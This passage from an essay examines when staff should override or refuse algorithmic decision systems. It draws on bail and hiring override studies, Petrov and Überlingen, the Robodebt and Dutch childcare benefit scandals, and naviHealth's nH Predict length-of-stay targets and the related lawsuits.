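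The call workers could have made these corrections without noticing the fault. They could listen to the call and check the county's records, which still held the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. A worker who joined later and learned to read the score first might not be able to do this. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder what would have happened if the tool had explained its scores. Workers might have seen the wrong inputs and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records. The same uncertainty applies to newer systems that give written reasons for their outputs.

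The corrected score is only another prediction, and a social worker's decision to offer services doesn't prove that a child was in danger. Still, the workers' decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the scores on their screens, which would be surprising if they had simply obeyed the tool.

Staff elsewhere corrected their system much less. In June 2017 a risk tool that US immigration officers used in detention decisions stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and their supervisors became more likely to overturn decisions to release. Because the tool could no longer recommend release, its recommendations to detain became less informative about the person, yet most officers kept following them.

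### When overrides make decisions worse

The Allegheny workers did well partly because the scores they departed from were faulty. Staff who overrule a system that is working as designed have a worse record.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The data covered 300,000 hires, according to ERE's trade-press article *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*. With the test, new recruits stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still overrule its recommendations, but among managers with similar applicants, those who did so more often hired people who left sooner. This is a comparison between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager with an awkward shift to fill may also have cared about something other than how long people stayed. But if managers had generally known something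 useful that the test missed, those who overruled it more often should have done better.

Bail decisions allow a cleaner test because the judge's task is narrow. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

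Mistaken overrides are hard to identify because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values rather than a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

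That estimate had to include people she had jailed. Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their records show roughly how such defendants behave when released. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across all the judges to what would happen if every defendant below a given score went free.

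By this measure, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The journal version (Angelova and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 90% finding. These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and assumed only the best or worst about jailed defendants, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, they got similar results with several methods of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

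The better judges had similar politics and experience to the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

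This is strong evidence against trusting an official's general impression over a tested score, but it applies less well to someone in Hart's position. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to notice something like a dialysis catheter. They also had a single lawful aim that the researchers could measure. A call worker in Allegheny County has to consider what the caller alleged and whether someone has recently investigated the family, so she can reasonably depart from a risk score even when she believes it.

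Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite three studies. The first found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. The second found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. The third found that an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

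### What an override is worth

Even a reviewer who is usually wrong when she overrides a system may be worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors (60%) but also overrides 95 of the 950 correct decisions (10%). Only 30 of her 125 overrides, or 24%, are right. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115, because she misses 20 errors and introduces 95.

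Her overrides prevent 30 errors and cause 95, so they do more good than harm if a missed error is more than 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2, times as harmful as a mistaken override. That is the case when a missed error could kill a patient and a mistaken override means an extra blood test, but not when a missed error is a small overpayment and a mistaken override stops a family's benefits. In general, the break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ *pc*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she wrongly flags. The calculation leaves out the time she spends reviewing.

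Changing the assumptions makes a large difference. Every row below covers 1,000 cases.

| Reviewer and system | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs; system wrong in 50 cases | 30 | 95 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Same reviewer; system wrong in 200 cases | 120 | 80 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Overrides only on a specific fact; system wrong in 50 cases | 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.3 |
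| Overrides 10% of cases at random; system wrong in 50 cases | 5 | 95 | 5% | 19 |

Most of the bail judges did about as well as a reviewer who overrides at random, and such a reviewer is worth having only if a missed error is at least 19 times as harmful as a mistaken override. The reviewer who waits for a specific fact reduces the total number of wrong decisions from 50 to 40. But she catches only half as many errors as the original reviewer, who is the better choice if a missed error is more than six times as harmful as a mistaken override. Waiting for a specific fact is therefore a good rule for ordinary cases but can be too strict when a missed error would be catastrophic.

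The second row shows why it helps to know about a fault. Most of the reviewer's overrides are now right because there are more errors to find, even though she is no better at her job than before.

Staff rarely know these figures for either themselves or the system, and the harm from a mistaken override may depend on its direction. A worker who sends an investigator to a family with a low score risks a needless and distressing visit, while one who declines to investigate a family with a high score risks leaving a child in danger. A worker could reasonably want stronger grounds for the second kind of override.

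### Petrov and Überlingen

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was monitoring the country's early-warning satellites when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He was supposed to pass such warnings up to commanders, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, the system was new and not yet reliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings. He later said he had been far from certain.

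On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty for the area, in Zurich, was covering two workstations and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the two planes' collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The DHL crew obeyed their system. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

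The Tupolev crew set aside a correct system without having discovered any fact it lacked. They had two conflicting instructions and followed the controller's, though he had less information than the software. He didn't know what the collision-avoidance systems had told either crew, and his radar picture lagged behind the aircraft. Aviation rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction came first. Regulators later stated explicitly that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise.

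Petrov could explain why he doubted the warning, and his reasons didn't come from the satellites. The Tupolev crew had only a few seconds, at night, and no comparable reason to think their system was wrong. It also told them to climb, which was safe only because the other aircraft would descend. Staff who depart from a directive that coordinates several people can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, even when their choice would be reasonable in isolation. Petrov's warning involved no such coordination, and his superiors could still have checked ground radar after he dismissed it. They would have lost some of the few minutes they had if he was wrong, but they might have started a nuclear war if he had confirmed a false alarm.

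Both stories are famous because of how they ended, so they are poor evidence of how often people are right to overrule a system. If the five missiles had been real, people would now cite Petrov as an officer who ignored his instruments.

### Which knowledge entitles staff to trust themselves

Staff have good reason to trust their own judgement when they know a fact that the system doesn't and that bears on the outcome. The Allegheny workers had the phone call and the correct records, and Hart had seen the catheter. The weaker bail judges also relied on things the algorithm ignored, such as an out-of-state address, but made worse decisions as a result. Staff can check a fact by asking whether a colleague who heard it would agree that it changes the answer. That is easy to imagine with the catheter and much harder with the address.

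A known fault gives staff a reason to doubt only the outputs it affects. If the county had told its call workers that the tool was reading some family histories as zero, they would have known to distrust low scores for families with long records, but would have had no new reason to distrust a score for a family with no history. A scandal about a different system is weaker evidence. The Dutch civil servants who had the tax algorithm in mind when they discounted a school board's score were understandably wary, but they knew of nothing wrong with that score.

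Staff can also recognise a category error, which is using a system for a question or kind of case it doesn't fit, as when Hart's hospital let a sepsis alert settle how much fluid to give. The Allegheny tool predicted what would happen to children over the following months, but the call worker had to decide whether today's allegation needed a visit. She could accept the prediction and still think it didn't settle that question. Petrov's reasoning was partly of this kind, because five missiles didn't look like the sort of attack the system was built to detect.

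A general hunch is a much weaker reason to overrule a system, even when it comes from an experienced person. Some people have good hunches, and the best judges may have been among them, but those judges had spent about as many years on the bench as the others. The researchers' estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10%, so a judge could hardly be sure she was one of them. She has particular reason to doubt a hunch that follows a recent disaster in someone else's case.

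A hunch is still a good reason to check further by opening the original record, examining the patient again or asking a colleague. If that turns up nothing, staff should usually follow the output, except when a missed error would be far worse than a mistaken override and the override is easy to reverse. A nurse who can't say why a patient worries her would be right to delay a risky drug for ten minutes while she finds a doctor, but not to cancel it.

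## What happened when staff objected from inside?

Staff who find a specific fact that contradicts a system's output still need someone with power to act on it, and in two welfare scandals nobody did. In Australia, a scheme that became known as Robodebt billed benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019 for debts that many of them didn't owe. In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded childcare benefits back from families it had wrongly treated as fraudsters. Officials in both countries put the problem in writing, but the demands continued for years.

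### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through the agency Centrelink, had long compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to be only a reason to investigate. Officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. This account comes from the final report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that the former judge Catherine Holmes completed in 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview.

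Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation called income averaging. Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The system divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as her income for each fortnight. If this was more than she had declared, the system asked her to explain the difference. If she didn't, or if she only confirmed the annual total, it raised a debt.

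Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If an income of $1,000 would have cut her benefit by $400 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × $400, or $5,200, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, in her case $520.

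The calculation would have been right if her employer had given the exact dates she worked, because the system would then have spread her pay over only those 13 fortnights. But employers could report the whole financial year as the period of employment. People like her therefore had to disprove their debts themselves, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect most debts to be based on averaging alone.

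### Objections before the scheme began

Human Services designed the scheme, but officials at the separate Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, objected almost at once. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists the warnings the inquiry uncovered. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that his team would not support the proposal because averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In January 2015 another manager, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services that the plan was inaccurate and probably unlawful, and that Social Services did not support it. Inside Human Services, Tenille Collins, an assistant director, worried that nobody had tested the idea with legal or outside experts.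 Her director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

For a few weeks these objections had some effect. In February 2015 Human Services officers told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March officials had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was required. They did not mention averaging in it, and falsely claimed that the government would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

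The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments prepared the proposal, which explains part of what went wrong. Holmes had thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped from the proposal. Both findings may be right if Withnell gave the officers an assurance that some of them had good reason to doubt. Either way, Social Services was right about the law but let the proposal go to Cabinet without the change it had said was necessary.

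### Colleen Taylor and her colleagues

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland who worked directly on the debts. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. Her objection was based on evidence in particular files, so a supervisor could have checked it by opening one of them.

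In February 2017 Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, directly because she suspected that other people were misleading Campbell. She wrote that the way staff assessed income and calculated debts had changed dramatically over the previous 18 months. The scheme continued, and Taylor retired in the middle of that year. According to The Canberra Times, she considered the public service callously indifferent to the people it served.

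Other staff gave anonymous accounts later. Johnson (2023) describes submissions to the Royal Commission in which frontline workers said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The workers feared repercussions if they identified themselves. People who write after a scheme has collapsed have an obvious motive to say they always knew, so Taylor's emails from the time are better evidence. But the submissions help explain why so few people wrote emails like hers.

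Frontline staff often could not correct a debt even when they agreed that it was wrong. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes a Senate inquiry that concluded, from the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury, that staff were "unable to override automated processes". A physician in Hart's emergency room could order a different treatment, but a Centrelink worker who accepted a recipient's explanation might have nobody nearby who could change the decision.

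Some staff also spoke anonymously to reporters, and by the end of 2016 press coverage was heavy and hostile. In January 2017 the department paused the online system. Weeks of public criticism had achieved what two years of internal objections had not. It is unclear how much the staff accounts contributed, because recipients were complaining loudly at the same time. The department used the pause to fix problems recipients had met during the rollout, but it continued averaging.

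### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the Australian government and can also open an inquiry without a complaint. Louise Macleod, a director in the Ombudsman's office, proposed such an inquiry in January 2017, and it went ahead. This was probably the best chance to stop Robodebt early, because the investigators came from outside both departments and were asking whether the scheme was lawful.

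On 16 January the Ombudsman's investigators met Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who had emailed concerns about averaging two years earlier. According to a sealed chapter of Holmes's report, findings from which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, Wilson did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. They later received that advice along with a 2017 advice more favourable to the scheme, and an explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014 and no longer needed legislation. Holmes found that the explanation was false, that the 2017 advice was wrong, and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

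In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it. The report made it harder to object afterwards than if there had been no investigation. A compliance officer who complained in May would have had to explain why she knew better than an independent watchdog, and a conscientious colleague could reasonably have deferred to it.

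Warnings kept coming from people with more standing than a compliance officer. In July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a senior director at the tax office, asked Human Services to stop using the tax data until it could assure him about how it was using the data. The same month the barrister Peter Hanks told a legal conference that income averaging was unlawful. Human Services' general counsel was in the audience and sent Campbell a summary.

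### What stopped it, and who answered for it

Robodebt ended after recipients went to court. In March 2019 the government's lawyers reported that one recipient's case "does not appear to be hopeless", which Holmes called a roundabout way of saying it had prospects of success. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, wrote that averaged tax data could not on their own show that someone had been overpaid. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

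The Solicitor-General considered much the same question as the Social Services lawyers had in 2014, and gave the same answer more firmly. Any minister or department head could have asked him during the five years in between. Renee Leon, who succeeded Campbell, testified that the minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert told reporters he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down, according to the Goulburn Post.

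Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless* says that by then the government had raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. SBS published an account of a man who took his own life over the notice he received. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a $1.8 billion settlement, which included refunds and cancelled debts.

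Officials took much longer to answer for it. *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It named Campbell and Leon. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme* (Mondaq) reports that the NACC reversed that decision in 2025, after its inspector criticised its head for taking part despite a conflict of interest and a former High Court judge reconsidered the matter. In March 2026, more than eleven years after Mason's email, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. It referred neither of the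 two to prosecutors, because the law bars using their key admissions in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits department paid part of parents' childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. The department's risk-scoring model, which took nationality into account, selected the claims that officials checked. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €9,000 and couldn't document the last €200 of her share would owe all €9,000.

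The model therefore affected whose claims officials examined, and the recovery rule made any fault they found ruinous for the claimant. An official who doubted the rule had less support than Taylor did, because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld the rule for years. Giest and Klievink (2022) found in *More than a digital system* that the department's structure changed only gradually during this period, while officials' work changed radically and led to faulty decisions.

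In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the benefits department, wrote a memo advising the department to compensate parents in a case known inside the tax authority as CAF-11 Hawaï. An anti-fraud team had stopped payments to families who used the same childcare agency. The Council of State had issued an important ruling on the subject earlier that month. The department did not follow Palmen's advice, and the memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, according to a committee chair who spoke in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The memo was about how officials had treated these families, so it doesn't show that anyone had noticed a fault in the risk model.

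The finance ministry later had the accountancy firm PwC trace what happened to the memo. A draft of PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het memo Palmen* (2021) quotes an official who wrote in 2020 that the benefits department had rejected Palmen's proposal to stop the CAF-11 action. According to the draft, minutes that might have led government auditors to the memo never reached them, and an employee could not explain why. PwC could not compel anyone to cooperate, and it reported that a member of the department's 2017 management team refused to be interviewed or to open their mailbox. The final report left it unclear how far the most senior officials and ministers had been involved.

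The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister responsible, agreed in a letter to parliament that prompt action on the memo could have prevented much misery. Many families had already lost their benefits when Palmen wrote it in March 2017, but officials went on stopping payments and reclaiming money for some time afterwards.

As in Australia, outside pressure did more than the memo. Parents, their lawyer, a few members of parliament and reporters kept pursuing the case, and in October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned weeks later. A second, broader inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which members debated with the government (Tweede Kamer, *Rapport parlementaire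 enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*).

Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for putting the scandal right. In September 2025 officials in the benefits service wrote an internal memo warning that the affected parents were not getting all the relevant documents about their cases. Her ministry said the memo never reached her, according to de Kruif in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. If the ministry is right, a warning can fail to reach the top even when the person there has good reason to want it.

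### Why the warnings failed

Taylor had files that showed no debt, the Social Services lawyers had the wording of the Act, and Palmen had a legal argument for compensation. They had good grounds to object, because their knowledge was specific and other people could check it. Their objections failed mainly because of where they went.

Most of the objections went to people who would have had to give something up to accept them. The Australian government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. If Human Services had accepted Mason's point, it would have had to give up most of those savings or ask Parliament to change the rules retrospectively for people who had already received their benefits. A help desk for compliance officers couldn't make that choice, and could probably do little more than explain the procedure to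 Taylor again. The ANU Policy Brief *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* summarises the Royal Commission's view that some senior officials were too responsive to what ministers wanted.

Objections also became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy. Murray Kimber, a branch manager at Social Services, wrote in a draft email in January 2015 that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but the wording became milder before the email went out. The lawyers wrote that averaging *might* be inconsistent with the Act, so a manager could still hope that it wasn't. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that lawyers finish a draft advice within three months or record why they haven't. Holmes, the commissioner, evidently thought that managers could more easily set aside an unwelcome opinion if it was still a draft.

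Taylor and the lawyers might have done better together. Taylor could have used their advice to tell Campbell that the department's method was probably unlawful, and the lawyers could have used her files to show that it was producing false debts. But they worked in different departments and at very different levels, and her emails don't mention the advice. Giest and Klievink cite research which found that public bodies often lack any way for the people who run a system to report back to those who plan it.

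Automation also left fewer people in a position to object, since staff who no longer speak to claimants can't notice that the claimants' explanations make sense. Robodebt's designers wanted as little human involvement as possible because the savings depended on it. When Michigan introduced software to detect unemployment fraud, its unemployment agency let go about a third of the staff who dealt directly with the public, according to Giest and Klievink. The agency later had to create new jobs to oversee the system.

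Taylor was asking her department to follow an Act that Parliament had passed, and the document Cabinet had approved didn't mention averaging. These facts weaken any argument by managers that staff shouldn't block an elected government's policy.

The warnings did have a delayed effect. Because Mason, Taylor and Palmen wrote theirs down, inquiries could later show that officials had known of the problems, and the 2014 advice became central to the finding against Wilson. This did not help people who had already paid false debts, but it gives staff a reason to object in writing even when they expect to lose. A spoken complaint would probably have left investigators with one person's word against another's.

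### Objections that succeeded

Margot Kersing, who studied welfare offices in Rotterdam for her doctorate, is pessimistic about objecting from inside. One of the propositions attached to her 2026 thesis, *The Digital Welfare State*, reads: "Loyal contradiction brings no real change, but activism does." Dutch doctoral candidates traditionally defend a list of such propositions, and this one is her opinion, not a finding of the thesis. Robodebt and the childcare scandal seem to support her view, but they are a poor sample, since both are famous because internal objection failed.

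We can't tell from two scandals whether internal objection usually works. If staff objected to faulty systems at 100 agencies and managers quietly fixed 90 of the systems, the other 10 might produce one or two scandals. If managers fixed only 10, there would be more scandals, but an inquiry into any one of them would still find that managers had ignored early warnings. The two scandals show only how objection can fail even when the objectors are right.

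Hindsight also makes the objectors look more reliable than they may be as a group. Investigators search the files for warnings that came true, but nobody holds an inquiry into schemes that staff warned about and that turned out to be fine. A manager who received Taylor's email in 2017 may have had other complaints that were mistaken. That doesn't excuse the failure to check hers, which would have taken one file and a calculator, but it does mean that managers can't simply act on every objection.

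There is little evidence that staff objections succeeded, and most of it is indirect. Macleod's proposal for an investigation succeeded inside the Ombudsman's office, although the investigation went wrong. Objections from Social Services put the need for legislation before two ministers, but it later disappeared from the budget proposal. UC Davis's decision to drop the BioButton monitor may be another success, although the hospital didn't attribute it to the nurses' objections.

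## When may staff refuse to carry out a directive?

When managers ignore a well-founded objection, staff can carry out the directive under protest or openly refuse. Refusal needs more justification than raising a concern does, because it withholds work that the institution can normally expect and may leave a patient or claimant waiting.

### Grounds for refusal

The simplest ground for refusing a directive is that it is unlawful, since an employer can't require staff to break the law. The difficulty is usually in knowing whether a directive is unlawful. A payroll clerk who sees software pay someone less than the minimum wage can look up the rate, but a claims handler may have no way to tell whether a denial breaches the patient's policy.

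Professional duty can justify refusal even where the law is unclear. Nurses, doctors and therapists answer to licensing bodies as well as employers, and an employer can't release them from the standards of their profession. Hart's objection rested on professional standards, since other nurses who had seen the catheter could have judged whether his worry was sound.

Staff may also refuse a directive if carrying it out would make them complicit in serious harm. This can apply to a directive that is lawful and breaks no professional rule, such as an instruction to end a discretionary payment to a claimant who will lose her home without it.

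A refusal of conscience can rest on convictions that colleagues may not share. A pacifist engineer might refuse to maintain targeting software that her government uses lawfully. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics accepted refusals of conscience, but excluded those based on prejudice or convenience and required nurses to stay until someone else could care for the patient. An employer can respect such a refusal by giving the work to someone else, without agreeing that the work is wrong.

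### Stepping aside or stopping the practice

A staff member who refuses to take part tells her manager that she won't process the file, and the manager can reassign it. One who tries to stop the practice altogether might withhold the file, persuade colleagues to refuse with her, or press the institution to withdraw the system. She is trying to decide for everyone, including colleagues who disagree and claimants whom the system helps, so she needs grounds that could persuade people who don't share her convictions.

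An employee who objects only on grounds of conscience is therefore justified only in stepping aside. If the directive is illegal or would cause serious harm, she can also be justified in trying to stop the practice, because a false debt notice harms the claimant just as much when a colleague sends it. Even then, she should usually make her case to managers, a union or a regulator instead of blocking the work on her own authority. A short delay is easier to justify if it prevents irreversible harm while someone with authority reviews the case.

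James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, use "refusal" for something more ambitious than declining a single directive. They argue that efforts to make government algorithms more accessible and transparent often leave the underlying injustices in place, and that people should be able to contest whether a government uses such a system at all. A benefits officer can decline to send a notice for a false debt without accepting this argument.

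A person who steps aside may also still be complicit in the wrong. The usual compromise over abortion lets a doctor decline to perform one but expects her to refer the patient to a doctor who will. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* takes this compromise to show that conventional medical morality regards complicity as much less serious than doing the wrong oneself, and argues that the convention may be too lenient. A caseworker may likewise be complicit if she passes a false debt to a colleague knowing that he will send it without looking. She can at least attach a note telling him why the debt is false.

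### The nH Predict targets

Staff at naviHealth, a US company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, faced pressure to end patients' care on the date an algorithm predicted. NaviHealth managed nursing-home care for UnitedHealth, Humana and other insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with 6 million earlier patients and estimated how many days of rehabilitation the patient would need. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for the health news site STAT, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their series.

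The company's case managers, who included nurses and therapists, gathered a patient's records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer made the final decision. Several former employees thought the prediction was useful as a guide, but said that managers treated it as a deadline after the takeover. According to internal documents, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days for 2022 and within less than 1% for 2023.

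The company calculated the variance across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. At that rate, one patient who needed three extra days would use up the extra days allowed for 30 patients. The 2023 figure also included patients who soon went back to hospital, whose short stays presumably made the target easier to meet.

Employees in at least two states had already complained in 2021 that reviewers had ended payment for patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything the employees sent, and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints.

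Former employees said that when staff repeatedly asked for longer stays, managers questioned them and raised the possibility of retraining. They said staff who missed the length-of-stay target risked discipline, including dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late. So her dismissal doesn't show that the company would fire someone over the target alone.

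A manager once told Lynch to ask a nursing home whether it had taught a 78-year-old man to get up and down his stairs on his bottom. She felt terrible but asked, and the home's director of rehabilitation said they weren't going to make him do it. The director didn't work for naviHealth and had no target to meet. Most of the case managers seem to have objected or asked for extensions and then complied. One refused to phone patients to ask why they had appealed, which seemed "almost like a threat". NaviHealth said it asked in order to find out what problems remained.

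UnitedHealth rejected claims that naviHealth used a tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so, and said medical directors made all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that the company didn't apply it to individual patients. The documents show that the target existed. The accounts of how managers enforced it come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and nobody has established how many patients lost care Medicare entitled them to.

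Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The regulator told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but can't end care on that prediction alone. A case manager can now cite the rule when she raises a clinical fact and a manager responds with the date the algorithm predicted, which gives her a better argument than she had in 2021.

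### The lawsuits

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), alleges that the company deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit. The plaintiffs in *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2023) make the same allegation against Humana.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the often-reported 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint in the suit against UnitedHealth. The complaint bases the figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the 90% how many of the other denials were wrong.

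In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, a judge dismissed several claims by patients' families because federal law overrides them, but let the families pursue breach of contract and a related claim of bad faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the question is whether the company kept that promise. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of care coordinators who make recommendations about post-acute care. The company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm's source code. The way it treated staff who departed from the algorithm's prediction may therefore help to decide whether it broke its promise to patients.

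The magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and planned for the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines.

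### What makes a worker complicit

The case managers didn't set the target or sign the denials, so whether they shared the blame depends on what counts as complicity. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give a detailed answer in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. The book starts from humanitarian work, but Slim (2013), in a review, thought it would be useful well beyond that field.

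*On complicity and compromise*, a summary of Lepora and Goodin's book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose involvement contributes nothing to the wrong is less than complicit. This may be true of an employee in another department who hears about the denials and does nothing.

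*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* sets out minimum conditions for complicity. The person must act voluntarily. She must know that she is contributing and what is wrong with the thing she contributes to, or be at fault for not knowing. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, so a case manager who hates a policy can still be complicit in it.

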